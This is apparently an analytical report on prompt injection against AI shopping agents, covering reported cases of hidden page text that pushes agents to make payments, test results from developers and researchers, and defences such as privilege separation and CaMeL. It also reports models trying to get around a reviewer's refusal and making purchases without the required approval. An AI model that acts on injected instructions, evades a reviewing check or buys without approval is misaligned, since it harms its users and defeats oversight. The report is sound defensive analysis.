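Unit 42 examined threats in its own monitoring data for a March 2026 report. The most common aim of the injections was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The report doesn't say how many pages these percentages represent, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are on the web.

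Its individual cases are more informative. Four of the 12 involve money:

- A script on one site tried to get an agent to sign the user up for a paid subscription.
- Text in another page's metadata directed agents to a payment link for a donation.
- A page selling running shoes for $45, supposedly half price, contained hidden text that used false authority to make an agent buy them immediately.
- Hidden text on two related sites told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal.

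Only the running-shoe case closely resembles ordinary shopping. An agent looking for shoes could have a good reason to open that page, just as the kettle agent had a good reason to open a stranger's buying guide. But the attacker ran the whole site, so this isn't an example of someone planting text in an honest shop's reviews.

The PayPal text appeared again in April in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani), a report from the security company Forcepoint. Some press accounts credit the find to Google, which published a report the same week, but Google's report doesn't contain the text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* correctly attributes it to Forcepoint, although Unit 42 had already listed the same website in March.

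Sewani argues that the exact amount and step-by-step directions show the text was ready to use rather than a test. This seems too confident, because someone writing a joke can also name an exact amount. Several of Forcepoint's other examples look like jokes or tests, including one that asks for a poem about corn. Another mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition. Forcepoint also found a page that used metadata to direct agents to a donation link, much like the one in Unit 42's report.

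Sewani inferred from the same wording on different sites that the people writing the injections have organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections in their data, but saw no evidence of coordination. People could be copying a well-known phrase from one another.

The clearest sign of an organised attempt to take money came in July, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by Zscaler, another security company. Zscaler found a site with fake software documentation. The attacker had filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a coding error would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 licence fee as the next step in fixing the error. The site also asked human visitors for money.

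Zscaler traced the site to an account on GitHub, a service for sharing code, with ten projects that link to similar sites. The projects' names suggest tools for tasks such as tracking trainer releases, booking restaurants and applying for visas. One of the linked sites is the running shoe page from Unit 42's report. That page looked isolated in March, but it was probably one of a set. Adding up the cases in the three companies' reports would therefore count some of them twice.

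The small sums may be deliberate. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that a payment of $1 to $5 might avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*). A user who has to approve each payment would almost certainly notice a request for $5,000, but might approve $3 for a licence that the agent describes as necessary.

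### Evidence that an attack worked

Finding hostile text on a page shows that somebody planted it, but not that an agent read it, followed it or completed a payment. Two of the five teams tested AI models with the text they found. Four of the five belong to companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

| Source | Tests of the injected text | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Google | None reported | Develops AI models and agents |
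| Khodayari and colleagues | Models followed it in 0.6% to 4.2% of runs, depending on the class of model | None evident |
| Unit 42 | None reported | Its parent company sells protection |
| Sewani | None reported | Forcepoint sells protection |
| Zscaler | 4 of 26 models made the payment | Sells protection |

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The two commercial models followed the injected text in five of 800 runs (0.6%), and the smallest open models did so in 50 of 1,200 (4.2%). The rate for small models reached 8% when they received the pages as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden.

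StakeBench reported much higher success rates, but it used attacks selected to suit the task. The injections from the web were mostly crude, and many were meant to disrupt automated copying. The low rates therefore reflect the text now on the web more than how an agent would respond to a carefully written review. Some of the rates are also misleadingly low because some pages were too long for some models, which then produced no summary and so couldn't follow an injection.

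Zscaler's test is closer to a purchase. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and sent it to the fake documentation site in an environment without real money. The agent paid when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash or either of two Llama models, but not when it ran on any of the other 22 models. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so the agent might have paid on another attempt with some of those 22.

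The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet is one of the few ways to check whether anybody paid. It had received money, but not in the small amount that the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that the payments came from earlier attacks. The site also took cards, but outsiders can't see those payments, and any that were made could have come from human visitors rather than AI agents.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes financial losses to these campaigns. Zscaler's report doesn't support that. Sewani similarly writes that every case in the Forcepoint collection ends with a real-world action, but identifies no agent that took one.

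Prompt injection has caused a documented loss outside shopping. In May 2026 an attacker used an encoded message on the social network X to trick the chatbot Grok and a trading bot called Bankrbot into transferring cryptocurrency. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000, and Giskard's *How Grok got prompt-injected* (2026) gives $150,000. The attacker addressed the bots directly, so the case is closer to direct injection than to injection through a hostile product review. But it shows that an agent with access to money can lose it if nobody has to approve the transfer.

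No comparable case is on record for a shopping agent, though a group of banks warned in September that such agents could increase fraud (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

The lack of documented cases is more reassuring about large thefts than about manipulated purchases. People would probably notice if $5,000 disappeared, and some would complain publicly, so large thefts from shopping agents are likely to be rare so far. A user whose agent was steered to the $58 kettle would have no reason to complain, so successful attacks of this kind could be fairly common but undocumented.

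### Copied shops in AI recommendations

Shoppers encountered fake shops through AI chatbots in 2026. *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a statement from the UK consumer protection body National Trading Standards, describes copies of real shops that take payment for goods that never arrive. Ask Silver, which runs a free scam checker, found that chatbots were recommending them. The fake shops were getting hundreds of visitors a day from these recommendations. The statement doesn't give the number of visitors who bought anything.

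The best documented example involves Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* that ChatGPT recommended fake sites when asked for the brand's popular bags. The real company had gone into administration in January 2026 and the retailer Next had absorbed it, so it no longer had its own official site.

National Trading Standards says that criminals are "poisoning" AI models by planting malicious documents in the data from which the models learn. That would be a different attack from prompt injection, and the evidence for it here is weak. The statement cites a general study which found that a small number of documents can poison a large model, but it gives no evidence linking poisoning to the fake shops. Anna Jones of Ask Silver called poisoning a possibility. Neither she nor National Trading Standards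 reports any injected text on the copied sites.

A simpler explanation is that people kept searching for a shop that had closed, and scammers ran the only sites claiming to be it. A chatbot searching the web for Russell & Bromley bags could then recommend a fake site without anyone having attacked the model. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, from late November, likewise describes AI bots as "accidentally" sending shoppers to scammers' sites.

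Zscaler's second case helps explain why a missing official site matters. It involved a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, that did contain hidden instructions to treat it as the official site. When Zscaler gave the models the real DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 accepted the copy. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy in a test that included other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw the copy alone. In the Russell & Bromley case, a chatbot had no real shop to compare with the fakes.

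The DeBank copy shows that criminals sometimes combine a fake site with prompt injection, so injection may have played a part in some of the copied shops. But criminals don't necessarily need injection. Landymore describes a BBC journalist who claimed in a blog post to be a hot dog eating champion, which was enough to get ChatGPT to repeat the claim to other users.

### From poisoned pages to affected purchases

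The share of poisoned pages can be turned into a rough estimate of how many purchases an attack would affect. Suppose that one page in 100,000 contains hostile text, which is close to the measured rate of one in 124,000. An agent reads 50 pages for each purchase, and hostile text succeeds half of the time when the agent reads it, as it roughly did in StakeBench. Let $p$ be the share of poisoned pages, $n$ the number of pages read and $s$ the success rate. If the pages are independent draws from the web, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

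$$1 - (1 - ps)^n \approx nps = 50 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.5 = \frac{1}{4{,}000}$$

The result depends heavily on the success rate. The 50% figure comes from attacks that researchers selected for a shopping task, whereas most of the text behind the one in 100,000 figure is crude and has other aims. With the measured rate of poisoned pages and the 0.6% success rate for commercial models, about one purchase in 400,000 would be affected. In most of those cases, the agent would do something like print random numbers, and the user would still get the right product.

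The larger problem is that a shopping agent reads pages about the product its user wants, often on one or two sites, rather than 50 random pages. Injected text is also concentrated on a few sites. The 9,676 pages containing it in Common Crawl belonged to only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each. An agent would therefore encounter none of it on most shopping trips, but might encounter a lot if it visited one of those sites.

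An attacker can also choose which page to target, so the risk to some buyers can be far above the average. Suppose agents make a million purchases a day and 250 of them, or one in 4,000, are affected. Those 250 could be spread across every kind of product. They could also all come from 500 people buying a quiet kettle, if all their agents opened the same popular listing and a hostile review on it worked half the time. Each kettle buyer would then face a risk of one in two, although the average across all purchases would still be one in 4,000.

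The overall share of poisoned pages hardly matters for a particular product. The risk depends on whether the agent opens a poisoned page, which may be almost certain if that page is a bestseller's listing or the first result for a common search. A rival seller has every reason to choose such a page, and needs only one. A review planted there would have added one page to the 9,676 that Khodayari and colleagues counted, and only if it had been in the part of the archive they searched and had used one of their phrases.

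## Tests of model training and filters

An agent that opens a popular kettle's page may well read a hostile review that a rival has planted. Its response depends on how the developer trained the model and on any filters around it. Developers have improved both a great deal since 2025, and in some of their own tests attacks now fail more than 99% of the time. Those tests mostly involve commands to do something the user plainly wouldn't want, so they are weaker evidence of how an agent would handle a review that only makes false claims about a kettle.

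### Training a model to ignore strangers' commands

A model that is good at following instructions will also follow some from the wrong people, so developers train it on examples where instructions from different sources conflict. They rank the sources, giving web pages no authority, and reward responses that respect the ranking.

For indirect attacks, a training example has three parts: the user's request $x$, an observation $o'$ that contains an injected command, and the response $y^*$ that the model should give, which usually means carrying on with the user's task. In the simplest version, the developer adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that response more likely:

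$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, o')\right]$$

If $x$ is a request for a quiet kettle and a review in $o'$ contains an instruction to buy a particular one, $y^*$ might be to open the next listing. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned its Gemini models on many similar cases, in which the injected text was meant to obtain sensitive information. It found that this process, which it calls "model hardening", made attacks less successful without much effect on normal tasks.

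A model learns most from attacks that still work on it, but people take a long time to write enough of them. Developers therefore use other AI systems to generate attacks, which they call automated red-teaming. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, through self-play, rewarding it for successful attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that customers can't use its skills.

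In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws, and the published work of others. Google reproduces each attack, generates variants of it, and sets some variants aside for testing. It then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without a defence to measure what that defence adds.

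One risk of this approach is that the model learns the habits of a particular attacker. OpenAI seems aware of this, since half of the prompts in one of its jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. But its main figures for prompt injection come from GPT-Red, which did supply training data.

### Screening text and checking actions

Training changes the model itself, while a detector is a separate program. Many detectors are classifiers that score each piece of text by how much it resembles an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the software can remove the text before the agent's model reads it. Google uses such classifiers with Gemini and adds reminders to keep to the user's task. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft's version is called Prompt Shields. Microsoft combines it with "spotlighting", which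 marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions.

Other checks apply to what the agent is about to do. OpenAI's Safe Url detects when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. Blockchain News reports that the software then either shows the user exactly what would be sent and requires confirmation, or blocks the request. A check like this can work even if nobody noticed the injection, because it only has to detect the leak.

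In OpenAI's coding product, a second model reviews certain commands before they run. In a test where the reviewer had just refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something similar. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A purchase is harder to check, because a program that examines only the order for the $58 kettle can't detect that the $45 one was quieter.

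### Ordinary product claims and false alarms

A detector faces a similar problem with a review that calls a loud kettle quiet. An honest review of a quiet kettle might use the same words, so the detector would need to know how loud the kettle is. In AgentLAB, a classifier sharply cut attacks on GPT-5.1, but much of the text in that experiment read like instructions.

Honest reviews can also look like attacks. Reviewers often tell readers to skip one product and buy another, and sellers urge people to order before a sale ends. Both are commands from strangers about what to buy, which is nearly what the detector is built to find.

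False alarms matter a lot because hostile pages are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injected text on about one page in 124,000, or about ten in 1.24 million. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Across 1.24 million pages, it would catch about nine hostile pages and raise about 12,400 false alarms.

If an agent reads 50 pages for each purchase, the chance of at least one false alarm is

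$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{50} \approx 39\%$$

A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would still interfere with about one purchase in 20. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more attacks.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it silently removes the flagged review, the user may lose the only report that the product's lid leaks. If it drops the whole listing, an honest seller loses a sale and probably never finds out why. If it asks the user, it uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and a user who has dismissed 20 pointless warnings is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

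### The developers' own measurements

GPT-6 Astra's results are especially relevant to shopping because it was the launch model for OpenAI's dots, the agents that can pay through ChatGPT Wallet. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Among direct attacks, 0.01% succeeded against Astra.

These figures are averages over single queries. Gray Swan, which ran the public competition, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests, with OpenAI's safeguards enabled. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use, and the harms included unauthorised payments. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

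The 8.5% figure allows 15 attempts, but that explains only part of its difference from 0.21%. If each attempt succeeded independently 0.21% of the time, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The two tests also use different attacks, and the 0.21% figure comes from the attacker that OpenAI trains against. The Gray Swan figure of 8.5% is therefore probably better evidence about attacks by strangers, although people wrote the Gray Swan attacks for other models and did not adapt them to Astra.

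A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task that included a simulated message board, where posts encouraged them to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, even though it had resisted over 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Astra also read the board but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure does not indicate how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary browsing. But it shows that Sol's resistance to GPT-Red did not carry over to every kind of hostile text.

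Astra's results don't apply to all of OpenAI's newer models either. In figures from October, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If both models took the same test, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often on GPT-6 Sol as on Astra. A shopper might not know which of the two was running their agent.

Anthropic's best result is for browser agents. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's browser test scenarios. Anthropic chose those scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet. Even if they were, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

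Attackers in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Comparing this 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% is unreliable, because the two companies may have used different selections of attacks and safeguards. Each company's comparison of its own old and new models is more informative, and both show attacks succeeding roughly a third as often as before.

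Google's figures for Gemini 2.5 come from a much harsher test. The attacker generated injections, discarded those that failed and kept developing the promising ones. In an email task, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. These results show that training can help a lot, but a persistent attacker can still succeed more than half of the time. The test dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about Gemini 4.

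Tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Newer models have also come out since September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, both in November 2026.

OpenAI also measured how often agents overstep when not under attack. It gave them workplace tasks with unclear instructions and complicated permissions, and told them when to ask the user for approval, such as before a purchase. Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so ordinary shopping should go better. But a model trained to ask for approval will sometimes fail to do so, whereas a wallet's fingerprint check applies every time.

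### One attempt and a hundred attempts

A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

After 300 attempts it is about 95%. An attacker who can practise on their own account may be able to make that many.

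Real attempts usually aren't independent, and this made a large difference in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78% after eight attempts and been practically 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

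The likeliest reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose scenario $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$, with an average of $\bar{p}$. Then, even if the attempts within each scenario are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right] \leq 1 - (1 - \bar{p})^n$$

The simple calculation on the right-hand side therefore overestimates the average whenever scenarios differ and there is more than one attempt. In an extreme case, the attack always succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The success rate is then 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100.

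The simple calculation can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who reads the agent's replies can improve the next attempt. The fiftieth attempt may be far more likely to work than the first.

In shopping, the hundred attempts may be 100 agents reading the same review. With a success rate of 1%, the expected number of victims is one whether or not the attempts are independent, but independence affects how the harm is spread. If the agents all run the same model, the review might have a 1% chance of fooling all of them and a 99% chance of fooling none. The attacker can find out which by testing the review on that model before posting it, and in the public competition, an attack that had worked once often worked again.

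Anthropic reported a 1% success rate for attacks on its Claude browser extension, using an attacker that it describes as trying and combining many known techniques. That 1% may already include several tries, so it would be wrong to use it in the formula as the chance that one try succeeds.

Adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in a coding test succeeded 0.41% of the time with 200 attempts per scenario, according to Digital Applied (2026). If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, Fable 5 is very hard to attack in that setting. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would succeed about 56% of the time.

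### Attacks adjusted to the defence

Many defences look strong because researchers test them with a fixed list of attacks. A detector trained on well-known phrases will catch those phrases, so a test that uses them measures little else. Google argues in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. An adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the defence, is a much better test.

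*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) is the main test of published defences against such attacks. The researchers attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special prompts, extra training and detectors. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

Google DeepMind had found a similar result a few months earlier. Its white paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, covers its own defences and several from the wider research community. SecurityBrief reports that these defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but were less effective against adaptive ones.

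These results suggest that installing one of the 12 defences is not enough to stop prompt injection. They are weaker evidence about what an ordinary seller can do, because the researchers were experts who put a lot of effort into attacking each defence. A seller may lack the skill and patience to do the same, but could copy an attack written by someone more skilled, as people already seem to do with injected text on the public web.

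Models have become somewhat more resistant to prompt injection since October 2025. Several developers now train their models on attacks from automated attackers, and the newest models resist tests that their predecessors often failed. The tests of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 used up to 200 attempts, which is more rigorous than running a fixed list of attacks once.

But outsiders have kept finding attacks that work. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that Claude for Chrome was among the targets. In November the security company PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a test built around office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark had successfully attacked. PromptArmor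 sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from showing that models are vulnerable, but a working attack on Gemini 4 Carbon is hard to dismiss as marketing.

So attacks are probably much harder now and take much more work, but they are still possible. It is less clear how much more work they take, because a success rate doesn't measure how many hours the attacker spent.

### The case for layers and constant updates

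The developers mostly agree that no complete fix is in sight. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Gavish writes that it is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on" from. PYMNTS describes Anthropic's 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk, even though Anthropic had built the attacker itself.

They argue that it is still worthwhile to combine several layers of protection and keep updating them. An attacker then has to get past the model's training, the detector and the checks on actions, and may have to start again after the next update. Many attackers will give up or choose an easier target. Companies deal with spam and card fraud in the same way, though they have never eliminated either.

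The argument is convenient for companies that want to sell agents now, but it is also reasonable. A shopper whose agent falls for one attack in 500 is much better off than one whose agent falls for one in 25. Gavish explains that Google can also block a new attack by changing the settings of its fixed rules, which is faster than retraining a model.

How much a second layer adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If $A$ and $B$ are the events that two layers miss an attack, then

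$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss only 1% when their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% when they miss exactly the same attacks, because the second layer then adds nothing.

Real layers probably fall in between. With Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so they prevented only about a quarter of the breaches. Google uses synthetic variants of known attacks to retrain its detectors, refine the prompts of its model-based filters and harden Gemini. This uses good data efficiently, but an attack unlike the known ones may get past all three defences.

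The fixed rules don't depend on that data in the same way. A rule that makes the agent ask before every payment applies even to attacks no one has seen before, but it only helps if the user can spot the problem.

Updates also depend on somebody noticing the attack. A buyer whose agent was steered to a slightly worse kettle probably won't notice, so developers may never add the review that caused the purchase to their catalogue of attacks.

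## Designs that limit what injected text can do

Training and filters make it less likely that a hostile review will fool the agent. Other defences limit what the agent can do if one does. These limits can reliably stop the agent from adding an extra item or changing the delivery address, but they do little to stop a false claim from swaying its choice between two kettles the user would have accepted.

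### Rules about which capabilities to combine

The simplest of these defences removes a capability the attacker needs. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The untrusted content contains the attacker's instruction, the agent looks up the private data, and the outgoing channel delivers it to the attacker. If any one of the three capabilities is missing, the theft fails. The kettle agent has all three, since it knows the user's address, reads strangers' reviews and can post a reply.

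The trifecta covers only theft, as Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An order for the wrong kettle reveals nothing private, but it still costs the user money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) includes such harms by widening the last capability. Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of the following in one session:

- process untrustworthy input
- access sensitive systems or private data
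- change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs to do all three shouldn't act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them.

The kettle agent needs all three, and removing any of them turns it into a different product. If it reads nothing written by strangers, it can only order a kettle the user has already picked, as Amazon's Auto Buy does. If it has no access to the user's account or wallet, it can compare kettles but can't pay. If it can't place orders, it can recommend a kettle and leave the purchase to the user. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private information. A person must confirm any reservation or deposit, and the assistant can't visit web addresses it has put together itself. The approval step for each Muse purchase fits the same rule.

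Willison considered the rule the best practical advice available to developers, but soon found a gap in it. Posting as simonw in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, he wrote that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things isn't safe just because it has no private data. For example, an attacker could still trick it into spamming a shop with false ratings. Meta also aims the rule only at the most severe consequences. It lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the lesser ones the rule doesn't cover, and these probably include recommending a worse product.

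Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of capabilities to another during a session, provided the switch interrupts the attack. A shopping service could do something similar with two agents, one that reads reviews but has no access to the user's account, and another that has access to the account but reads no reviews. However, the first agent still has to tell the second what it chose. If it sends a paragraph explaining its choice, that paragraph could include an instruction from a review.

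### Turning reviews into numbers

Privilege separation prevents the component that reads untrusted content from taking consequential actions itself. In the version that Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. The quarantined model's answers go into variables that the privileged model can pass along but can't read. This design can summarise an email for the user, but it can't choose a kettle, because the privileged model would learn nothing from the reviews. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) solves this by restricting the form of the messages that the quarantined model can send to the privileged one.

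Jacob and colleagues let the privileged model read an answer only if it is a whole number, a decimal number, a true-or-false value, or an item from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can hold a new sentence. Their design also limits how many answers can go through at once, so an attacker can't encode a message in a long series of numbers.

Their shopping agent handles a product page as follows:

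1. The software gives each review to the quarantined model, which has no control over the agent's actions.
2. The quarantined model returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is.
3. The system takes the median of each score and counts the reviews.
4. The privileged model reads these numbers along with the rest of the page, and chooses what to click.

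A hostile review can still distort its own two scores, but the median limits the effect. Suppose a listing has $m$ honest reviews and $k$ fake ones. As long as $k < m$, the median support score stays between the lowest and highest honest scores, whatever the fake reviews contain. The protection is weak for a listing with few reviews. If one honest review scores 2 and one fake review scores 10, the median is 6. The agent can at least tell from the review count that this median may be unreliable.

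The researchers tested this in WebShop, the simulated shop that AgentLAB also used, with 500 shopping requests and GPT-4o choosing the actions. WebShop has no reviews, so they had GPT-4o write some. They added an injection to one review of the product the user wanted, to make the agent leave and buy something else. They ran each request five times and counted an outcome if it occurred in at least three runs.

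| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed, no attack | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Attack success | 31.7% | 0.0% |

The attack success rate covers only products that the agent normally found. It is the share of these that the agent visited under attack but passed over for another product.

The defence stopped the attack completely and had no measurable effect on the number of completed requests, which differed by three out of 500. However, the agent failed at nearly four-fifths of the requests even without an attack, so a defence had little room to make it worse. WebShop scores a purchase on attributes and price, and the reviews were added later, so losing their details may not have mattered much. In the same paper, a program that fixes software bugs had to work without the text of the bug reports. The success rate of attacks on it fell from 98.9% to zero, but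 the share of bugs it fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%.

The kettle purchase is closer to the bug reports in this respect, because the user cares about noise and neither score measures it. A developer could add a noise score, but would need to anticipate every such question, including whether the lid leaks.

The shopping design also protects the agent only from injections by reviewers. The privileged model still reads the rest of the page, including the seller's title and description. A hostile seller could put an injection there, an attack that Jacob and colleagues didn't test. Their method would work on descriptions too, but the agent would then have even less information about the product.

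### Three designs for a product recommender

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, compare ways to build a program that reads reviews and recommends products but does not buy them. They recommend a map-reduce design, in which a separate model call turns each review into ratings for fixed categories, such as "easy to use", and the program then combines the ratings.

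| Design | What a hostile review can do | Cost to the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads all the reviews | Promote its product or discredit others | None |
| The same model cites a review for each claim | The same, but some of it becomes visible | Checking the citations |
| Map-reduce | Change the ratings of the product it appears under | Choosing the categories |

Citations mostly help the user check the product that the program chose, and may not reveal why it rejected the others. In the kettle example, the user might see three genuine reviews that praise the $58 kettle and never learn that the program rejected the $45 one because of a hostile review.

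With map-reduce, a review of one kettle can't affect the ratings of another. A rival seller could still post a bad review of the $45 kettle, but it would be weighed against that kettle's other reviews. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection can still get its own product top marks in every category, as a glowing fake review can.

This is a real improvement, because the attacker has lost the advantage of giving commands. What remains is the ordinary problem of fake reviews.

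### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Ratings can be numbers, but other tasks require the agent to move text, such as a name or an address, from one place to another. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which allows this. A privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The program can call a quarantined model to interpret that text, but the quarantined model can't change the program.

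A CaMeL-style program for the kettle might look like this:

1. Search for electric kettles, and keep those that cost less than $60 and arrive by Friday.
2. Have the quarantined model estimate each kettle's noise from its reviews.
3. Put one of the quietest kettle in the basket.
4. Set the delivery address to the one saved in the user's account.
5. Ask the user to approve the order.

If $K$ is the set of kettles left after the search and $\hat{n}_k$ is the noise estimate for kettle $k$, the program buys

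$$k^* = \arg\min_{k \in K} \hat{n}_k$$

Hostile text can change $\hat{n}_k$, and so can change which kettle wins. It can't add a sixth step.

Fixing the steps doesn't by itself protect the values that go into them, so CaMeL also records where each value came from. According to TechSpot, the software running the program can block an action that depends on a sensitive value from untrusted content, or ask the user to confirm it. For example, a developer could require the delivery address to come from the user's account. An address the quarantined model found in a review would then fail the check.

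No equally strict rule can apply to the choice of kettle, because banning orders influenced by untrusted text would block every order based partly on reviews.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *AutoDojo* (2026) later tested CaMeL on newer models, and attacks again rarely succeeded. The delay is a bigger drawback than the drop in completed tasks. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, found that tasks took an average of 165 and 105 seconds with CaMeL on two models, up from 11 and 14 seconds without a defence. A wait of two or three minutes is probably acceptable for a purchase such as a kettle if the user is doing something else.

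### Fixed plans on real websites

CaMeL needs a description, in advance, of what its tools do and what their output looks like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, explains that the planner has to write code for reading a tool's output before it has seen any. A shop's software interface can come with such a description, but a web page usually doesn't. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) adds that a click at the same point on the screen can open a product, submit a purchase or delete an item, depending on the page.

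*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a screen. The planner can't look at the screen, so it writes a separate branch for each thing that might appear there, such as a cookie notice. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks.

This design was much less successful than CaMeL was on AgentDojo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28% of 109 desktop tasks with one plan, all of which it could complete without the defence. With five plans, at least one worked for 57% of the tasks, the basis for the paper's headline figure. A shopper can't count on the best of five attempts, because one of the failed attempts might place an order.

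The branches also let attackers influence which path the agent takes, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, if the plan includes a fallback in case the $45 kettle is out of stock, an attacker who can make the quarantined model report that it is out of stock can trigger the fallback without adding any step to the plan. In the researchers' demonstration, an advert that imitated a cookie notice got the agent to click through to another site.

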